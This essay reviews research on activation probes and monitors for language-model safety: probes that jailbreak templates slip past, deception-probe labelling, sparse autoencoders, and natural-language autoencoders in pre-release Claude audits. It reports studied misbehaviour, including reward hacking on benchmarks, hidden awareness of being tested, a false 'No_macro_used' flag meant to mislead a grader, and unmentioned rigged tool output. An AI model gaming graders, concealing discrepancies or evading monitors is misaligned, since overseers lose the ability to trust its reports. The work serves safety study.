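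They also found that three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked their rewards in 50% to 96% of attempts on three common agent benchmarks. Their definition of reward hacking is broad, since it includes reproducing a solution from memory when the instructions ask the model to solve the problem itself. But if the rate is anywhere near this high, the problem of rare events largely disappears, as the last row of the base-rate table shows. A probe that would be nearly useless for finding one harmful request in 10,000 could still help a developer find training tasks that reward cheating.

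Even a small false-positive rate can produce many false alarms in a search through everything a company's models have done. Goodfire mentions that one investigation by Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce up to 4.8 million false alarms.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when they monitor the chain of thought. The significance of this result depends on how the researchers confirmed those cases. If a person or a stronger model confirmed them by reading the transcript, then the evidence was in the text and a better text monitor would have found it. A case that the text couldn't reveal would be missed by any text monitor, and researchers would have to confirm it another way, such as by altering the activations and observing a change in behaviour. Developers may prefer the probe in either case,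 since having a second language model read every transcript is slow and expensive.

### Position at each layer and movement between layers

If unsafe behaviour comes from unstable dynamics, then the way activations change should be informative, and not only where they are at a given moment. Sim and Park tested this for harmful prompts. At every layer they measured how far the last prompt token's activation lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary, which gave each prompt a profile across the layers. They then described the profile with three groups of features:

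- Position features include the distance from the boundary at the last layer and the share of layers on the unsafe side.
- Movement features add up the steps towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next.
- Shape features include the first layer at which the profile crosses the boundary and how directly it gets to its end point.

| Features | AUC, benchmarks used in training | AUC, three hard benchmarks left out in turn |
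|---|---|---|
| Position | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Movement | 90.0% | 78.1% |
| Shape | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Position and movement | 95.5% | 82.3% |
| All three | 95.5% | 82.1% |

Adding movement to position made almost no difference. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall on the benchmarks left out of training rose from 29.8% to 30.4%.

The feature groups aren't fully separate, because the position features include the average change per layer from the first layer to the last, which is a kind of movement. Position and movement also contain much of the same information, since the activation at the last layer is the first one plus every step in between. A small neural network given only the steps reached an AUC of 94.5%. Movement therefore carries information, but it adds very little once a monitor has the position.

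This counts against dynamics as a source of better monitors for harmful prompts. It is weaker evidence on whether instability causes failures, because a prompt is labeled harmful whether or not the model refuses it. A test of instability would have to compare harmful prompts that the model refused with similar ones that it answered.

Changes from token to token may be more useful. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token as seven reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, then summarised the score's trend, how much it fluctuated and where it settled. On six datasets, these features helped most when an ordinary probe did badly. Whenever that probe's AUC was below 70%, the features improved it, by 21.7 points on average. These cases also had the most room for improvement.

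The probes' performance depended heavily on how activations were combined across tokens. Probes that used only the last token did poorly, while averaging over tokens or taking the maximum gave AUCs between 78.5% and 97.4%. For prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the last token worked better and that averaging diluted the signal. At a prompt's last token, just before the answer, the model has read the whole request, whereas activations in the middle of a long chain of reasoning may reflect only the current sentence.

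The results from Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't conflict with those of Sim and Park, because the first study followed a score over the text and the second followed it through the layers at a single token. A probe's score would rise and fall as the model's reasoning moved between topics, even in a perfectly stable network, so the results from Chrabąszcz and colleagues aren't evidence of instability. Comparing the probe's curve with one from a text classifier run on the reasoning after every sentence would show how much of the benefit requires activations.

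In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the movement of activations to rate whole models instead of single prompts. They fitted a flat surface to a model's activations on harmless conversations, then measured the angle at which its activations moved away from that surface as a jailbreak progressed. The angles for jailbreaks and harmless conversations differed more clearly in safer models. Across more than 40 models, rankings based on this difference agreed closely with red-teaming rankings and took less than 1% of the resources.

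That could help a developer who wants to check every saved version of a model during training. But Lin and colleagues judged their method by how well it agreed with tests of output. The more closely the two agree, the fewer failures the method can have caught that the output tests missed.

### What the next-token probabilities reveal

Between the text and the activations lie the logits, the model's next-token scores. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, asked how much of a jailbreak's progress is visible there. They made one list of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another of words typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each step $t$ of the answer they calculated

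$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average logit of the ten highest-scoring tokens from that list. The measure needs no training. If "Sure" and similar tokens average 12 and "Sorry" and similar tokens average 9, then $S_t$ is 3 and the model leans towards complying, whichever token the software picks.

The study applied three kinds of jailbreak to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of jailbreak and model. The first step at which $S_t$ fell below zero predicted whether the attack would fail, with an AUC of 78%. Averaging $S_t$ over only the first five tokens gave 77%. Simply searching the finished answer for refusal phrases gave 75%, so the main benefit of using the logits is getting a similar prediction sooner. All of these figures were measured against labels from Llama Guard, a text monitor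 that read the answers to classify which attacks had succeeded.

Park and colleagues also compared the logits with a probe on activations, which scored each answer along a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts.

| Model | AUC from logits, whole answer | AUC from activations, whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 73% |
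| Mistral 7B | 68% | 91% |
| Average | 74% | 83% |

Monitors that read activations did no better than monitors that read logits on Llama and Gemma, but did much better on Qwen and Mistral. The logit monitor's weak result on Qwen may partly reflect its fixed English word lists, since lists adapted to the model recovered more of the signal. Each model's figure is based on only 180 attacks, and in two of Llama's three conditions, five or fewer attacks succeeded.

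They used the measure as a defence by replacing an answer with a refusal if $S_t$ had not fallen below zero within five tokens. This reduced successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. They report no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions, which is surprising, because the rule blocks answers that never lean towards refusal, and helpful answers would seem to be among them. They note that the sign of $S_t$ on harmless text depends on its format, not on safety, so the rule may partly detect the format of the attacks. When they put harmless requests into the same format, the rule blocked 46% of the answers. This fell to 12.6% when the rule also required a warning sign in the logits before the answer began.

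The method needs the logits of every token on the lists, so the top 20 that some services provide are not enough. An outsider therefore usually can't use it on a closed model. A developer with all the logits can use it, but normally has the activations as well.

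## Tests in which activation monitors fail

A developer with full access to a model's activations can still build a probe that misses dangerous requests. The probe may read the wrong token, or the model may change after the probe is trained. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with harm in its training data, such as a writing style. These faults need different fixes, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

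### Probes that read only the last token

SafeSwitch, a safety system from 2025, runs a small classifier on the activation of a prompt's last token before the model writes anything. If the classifier detects a harmful request, the system turns on a component that steers the model towards refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual, so the defence depends on a single vector.

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes of this kind on three models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. Doda then put harmful requests that the probes hadn't seen into jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role-play, obfuscation or extra instructions. The last row of the table shows false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

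| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the false-alarm rates are already high. The probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests alone don't explain the misses. Larger probes didn't reliably help. Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. Raising this to 1,024 increased the share of jailbreaks caught to 78.0% for Llama, hardly changed it for Mistral and lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo.

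Doda then ran the same probes on earlier tokens. Software could find the original request word for word in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. The highest score there averaged between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 at the last token. Doda concludes that the probes can detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer can at the end.

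Harmless prompts also produce high scores, which makes the scores weaker evidence than they seem. In Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests inside missed jailbreaks. A monitor that used the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every harmless prompt in all three models.

A model of the whole sequence did much better. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states. One learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. Let $Z$ be the sequence of activations for the user's $T$ tokens, each reduced to 64 dimensions, and let $P_H$ and $P_B$ be the likelihoods that the harmful-prompt model and the harmless-prompt model give it. The score is

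$$s = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{P_H(Z)}{P_B(Z)}$$

This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed, 106 of 118 for Mistral and 310 of 328 for OLMo. It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts, between 6% and 15%. But the test didn't include harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the method may be responding to the template's odd text rather than the request inside it. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

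It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from reading the last token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a linear probe for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B. The training data included four kinds of jailbreak, and the test data included two others. The probe's AUC on the test data was about 99.9%. Reading a single token at the end of the user's turn worked about as well as taking the highest value over all tokens. The models and jailbreaks differ from Doda's, but the result suggests that adding jailbreaks to the training data could fix much of the problem without a sequence model.

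Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is most visible at the end of the template suggests another reason for the misses. A last-token probe may learn partly to predict refusal, which a successful jailbreak prevents. None of these explanations requires instability, because the probe could be misreading evidence that is present and stable.

### Probes that outlive the model they learned from

Developers update their models, and an update can move activations across a boundary that a probe learned earlier. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with a classifier for toxic comments. They took last-token activations from two Qwen models, scaled each one to length 1 and trained the classifier on them. They then disturbed the activations of new comments and left the classifier unchanged:

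$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\lVert z + \varepsilon\rVert}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

At $\sigma = 0.02$, the classifier's AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had confidence above 0.8. A developer who watched only the confidence scores could easily miss the failure.

The paper describes this disturbance as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula implies about 31 degrees. The formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$, and it is added to a vector of length 1. One degree is right only for another version of the test, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every activation. If the formula is right, the classifier is fairly robust,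 because its AUC fell by less than 5% at $\sigma = 0.01$, which corresponds to a rotation of about 17 degrees.

Some of the other results are hard to explain. Adding one small fixed vector to every activation shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, which should hardly change their order. AUC depends only on that order, yet the paper reports an AUC near 50% for the largest drift of this kind too. The paper also calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8 at $\sigma = 0.02$. At that ratio, noise would reverse a score of typical size only about 5% of the time, far less than the 50% expected from guessing.

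Random noise is also a poor model of an update, because an update would tend to shift the activations of similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their simulated drift may not reflect real updates, and list the size of real drift as an open question. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest a milder effect. A fixed probe kept an AUC of almost 100% on Jiang and colleagues' dissociated models, and the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues measured barely changed when they fine-tuned models to comply. Those changes were small, though, and a major new version could easily be different.

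Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless comments about 20% harder to separate. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could come from model size.

They propose retraining the probe with every update and checking it on fresh labelled examples, but they didn't test how much performance this restores. Retraining a probe takes little compute, so most of the work would be collecting the labels. The simulation doesn't establish that real updates break probes, but a developer can find out by running the old probe on the new model before release.

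### Question marks and writing styles

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a probe to detect harmful prompts. In an early version of their data, the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe trained on that data could have learned to separate the two sets by punctuation and then missed any harmful request phrased as a question. The team noticed the problem when they inspected the features that best separated the sets, and they removed such formatting differences before training the final probe.

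A high test score doesn't rule out that a probe has learned an accidental pattern in its training data, because the test data often share that pattern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. It supports this by comparing ordinary probes with probes deliberately trained on those features alone.

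Deception probes have had similar trouble. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Probes trained with added examples in just four styles also worked on styles absent from training. This is encouraging because a modest amount of varied data seems to have helped the probes distinguish signs of deception from style.

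The same study found a limit that more styles wouldn't remove. Some of its probes detected only that the prompt called for deception. Such a probe could warn that a model is working under deceptive instructions even when its answer happens to be correct, but it couldn't tell a successful deception from a failed one.

Another approach is to restrict what the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It divided the training activations into their main directions of variation and looked for a subset that would carry over to the test settings. Ranking the directions using data from either the training or the test settings did not find one. The study instead had a language model judge which directions seemed to reflect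 deceptive behaviour rather than surface patterns.

A probe can also detect something other than what its developers say it detects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who contradict known facts. The probes differed mainly in their training data. Developers had presented some of them as deception probes, but these had effectively learned to detect lies. Lying and deceiving are different, because a person can deceive with a true statement and an actor can say something false without deceiving anyone.

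Better data also won't be enough if a model has an incentive to hide, since researchers have shown that training can make its activations evade a monitor.

### Deciding what counts as deception

To train or test a deception probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, the most worrying kind. A system deceives strategically when it tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something.

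One difficulty is telling whether a model deceives strategically, like a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, or by reflex, like an opossum playing dead. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been concealing its bias on purpose, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. The sleeper agents' response to a trigger may also be a reflex. If it is, a probe that detects it may not work on a model that plans its deception.

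Role-play also makes it unclear whether a model is deceiving someone or writing fiction. One test casts the model as a secret service agent and has the president ask whether documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its character's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who had probably written the prompts in this benchmark, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has a similar weakness because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate invented persona. A probe that does well on that test, as in the work on selecting directions, may therefore have learned to recognise deception by a fictional character.

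An apparent lie can also be an awkward attempt to follow instructions. In a test on Gemma 3 27B, the user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma gave a wrong answer, then often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests that it didn't mean to deceive the user.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false answers were honest.

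They consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient by itself:

- Researchers could label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes.
- They could use written reasoning as the label. This works when a model states its intent, but it would label silent deception as honest, and silent deception is where an activation monitor would be most useful.
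- They could fine-tune a known belief into a model, but they would have to check that the model really holds it.
- They could study agents whose actions contradict their words. This is better evidence of belief, although real settings offer many other explanations for the same behaviour.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't rule out that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic deception, but nobody can confirm it without the missing examples of strategic deception. They also point out that deception may have no common internal mechanism. Similarly, a chess program can often play the same kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, even if no internal feature represents that attack.

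Most of these labelling problems apply equally to monitors that read text. They are more serious for activation monitors because the main argument for reading activations is that doing so could reveal deception that leaves no other trace.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used their harmful-intent task to test whether sparse autoencoders make probes less reliant on surface cues. They expected a probe that uses only a few relevant autoencoder features to do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar data, because it should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

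A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A further test showed that the autoencoders lost relevant information. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the original activations. On unfamiliar data, the probe's AUC was 4.8 percentage points lower with the original autoencoder and 3.9 points lower after fine-tuning. On familiar data, the drop was at most about a quarter of a point, so a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

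The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the researchers used autoencoder features to find the question-mark problem, and cleaning the data helped both methods. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such problems about as well. They also found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary probes by adding autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being misled repeatedly by early gains that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

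An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. This is another reason to doubt that the number of active features is a sign of a jailbreak, since many of them may not correspond to anything the model represents.

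### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the same DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its earlier aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. One example is finding a hidden objective that someone has trained into a model.

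The experience with autoencoders was an important reason. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error without knowing what a given error meant for any practical use, and it learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It also faced general obstacles, since other parts of a network can compensate when a researcher disables one component, and autoencoders' reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing. The team recommends trying prompting, steering and probes before anything more complicated, but still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

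Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers have made plenty of progress in finding circuits that are simple and faithful to what the network does, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. A commenter objected that full human understanding is unattainable, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold.

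*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore activations, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical value of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but expects too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are partly right and proposes a third approach based on predictive concept decoders.

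For detecting harmful requests, the evidence favours the pragmatists, since a simple linear probe beat a much more elaborate tool. But a probe's score isn't enough to determine whether instability causes a failure, because it doesn't show whether the margin is thin or the gain is high. A developer needs to know which it is to repair the network. That may not require full reverse-engineering, since Yona and colleagues explained and patched the repeated-word failure without understanding the rest of the model.

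## Audits of frontier models that read their activations before release

Auditors examining a new model before release may have only a transcript in which it did something odd, and may not know which property to train a probe for. A tool that described activations in words would suit them better than a probe. Anthropic has built one and used it in its audits of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

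### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error:

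$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is a choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

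The reconstructor would score 0 by always guessing the average activation and 1 by reconstructing every activation perfectly. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the squared error from guessing the average, so a typical error is still about 55% as large. The score weights each part of an activation by its size rather than by its effect on behaviour. A small component that determines whether the model refuses could therefore be missing from the text without lowering the score much.

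The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of each passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing got steadily worse during training.

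### Editing an explanation to change the output

Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", it already represents "rabbit" as a possible end to the next line. The explanations for Opus 4.6 at the same line break also mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed every "rabbit" in an explanation to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation $h$ at the line break:

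$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some verses were garbled.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. The one that Jiang and colleagues built into their dissociated models was only 6% as long. So the poem shows that the edited text gives a meaningful direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model's ordinary choice depends on that direction. A stricter test replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer that earlier work had linked to planning. An autoencoder may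 therefore describe a plan correctly at a layer where changing the plan has little effect.

### Replies in Russian and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The mention doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the explanations had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers examined five such transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

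This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Retraining without them would test the cause directly, but the match is hard to dismiss as luck because the explanations came before the search.

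The second case began when automated tests showed Opus 4.6 ignoring the results of its tools. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that stored answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends with 91" contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92".

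The graph was necessary because an explanation describes what an activation contains but doesn't show what changed the outcome. "Deception" could appear in an explanation because the model was about to deceive, because it had detected a contradiction, or because the verbaliser had inferred it from the rest of the activation. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can make inferences that the target never made, while a linear probe has much less capacity to do so.

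Output checks caught both faults, since the Russian reply was plainly visible and the transcript contained both 491 and 492. Reading activations helped explain the faults rather than detect them. That is still valuable, because a developer who knows about malformed data can correct it instead of training the model not to show the symptom.

### Invented details

Explanations often contain false statements. One included the false claim that the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" appeared in the text before the couplet. Another named a particular historical chronicle that was never mentioned in the passage, which was about Korean historical records.

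Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't remove them.

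These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model has concluded or intends, and there is no original to compare them with. It seems reasonable to trust a recurring theme more than a striking sentence that appears once, but researchers have so far tested that rule only on claims about the text.

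### Recognising a test without saying so

A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers can allow for this if the model writes that it may be in a test, but it may represent that possibility internally without writing it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario might be a test, but explanations of its activations did, including one that described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

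To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. A transcript counted as showing test awareness if a grading model found it in any of the 50 explanations. The table gives some rates for Opus 4.6, including figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work.

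| Setting | Transcripts whose explanations showed test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

The model never stated suspicion in the destructive-coding test. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate from explanations was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

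A transcript counts as positive if any of its 50 explanations does, so a small error rate per explanation can become a large one per transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. In ordinary use, it flagged under 1% of transcripts, or fewer than about one explanation in 5,000, which suggests that such errors are rare. But benchmark questions also look different from ordinary requests. Some explanations for SWE-bench Verified named the benchmark, which shows that the activation contained information about where the problem came from. A model could represent that information without treating the situation as a test in which it should behave differently.

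Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when the model should have become more or less suspicious. They compared tests with real use, and also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. With the rewritten prompts, the measured rate was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

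Both checks change the text as well as the model's likely belief. Someone reading only the prompts would also find the rewritten ones less like a test, so the verbaliser could be judging the text from information in the activation rather than reporting the model's belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less opportunity to do this than a model with the full transcript, because it sees only one activation. Asking a text monitor how test-like the same transcripts seem would help show how much the explanations add.

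The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, explanations showed awareness less often than the model's own words did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand accounts for part of this, but even tokens right next to a written statement of suspicion had explanations that didn't mention it. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model thinks it is being tested.

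Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six newer models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. They also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed. A text monitor can read these statements, but because they also appear when there is no test, they don't by themselves establish that a model reliably distinguishes tests from real use.

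Models may also represent the process that grades them. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable, "No_macro_used", set to "True". Explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but the model's text mentioned neither the grader nor this purpose. A careful reader of the script could have noticed that the variable was false, but could not have learned why the model added it.

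Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, summarises a larger measurement from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments that were easy to exploit, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, compared with about 3% in real use. By this account, the awareness affected how the models presented their work, such as how much they hedged, but not the code itself. This distinction matters because a model can tailor its work to a grader without doing anything dangerous.

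### Suppressing test awareness and running the test again

The most direct way to find out whether a safety test gives misleading results is to suppress the model's recognition of the test and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic made steering vectors for this during the audit of Opus 4.6. The researchers took the activations from a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracted the activations produced by a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream should increase the model's awareness of being tested, and subtracting the vector should reduce that awareness.

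They subtracted the vectors in nine alignment evaluations, at strengths of up to 0.1, where 1.0 is the length of a typical middle-layer activation. In six of the nine, the model showed almost no awareness in its explanations or its words even before steering. In the other three, both kinds of awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger. In a separate set of six evaluations, steering in one direction raised the rate of awareness measured from the explanations, and steering in the other lowered it.

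This experiment is weaker support for the autoencoder than it might seem, because the researchers added a direction to the activations and then looked for it with a tool that reads activations. A positive result shows that the tool can detect the direction after it has been added, but not that the same direction was active for the same reason before.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how the steering changed awareness, but not whether Opus 4.6 then behaved worse, so their experiment covers only the first half of the test. To complete it, testers have to count harmful actions without steering, with steering, and with a random vector of the same length added as a control. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, 12% when testers suppress its test awareness, and 3% with the random vector. Then the ordinary test probably understated the danger. If the random vector also produced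 12%, the steering might have just damaged the model.

Comparison with a random vector doesn't rule out an overlap between the direction for "this is a test" and a direction for general caution. They could overlap because safety tests tend to contain warnings, secrets and threats, and subtracting the test direction might then make the model more careless in any setting. Testers could check this by applying the same steering to real conversations with similar content, where there is no test to recognise. If steering doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour in tests, the model might be safe whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering might have left it enough awareness of the test to keep behaving well.

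Even a positive result wouldn't be evidence of instability. At a strength of 0.1, the push at one layer is fairly small, but the testers repeated it at every layer, so the total could be much larger. If behaviour worsened, the most likely explanation would be that the model had steadily represented the test and acted on it, which would be a case of hidden content.

One small experiment on Opus 4.6 did change something the model represented but never mentioned, and then measured its behaviour. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward, though the explanations showed that it had registered which numbers earned it.

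Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited those explanations so that "reward" became "penalty", converted the change into a steering vector and added it at a single token of the system prompt. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. This is better evidence than the poem because the edit changed the apparent reward without mentioning odd numbers.

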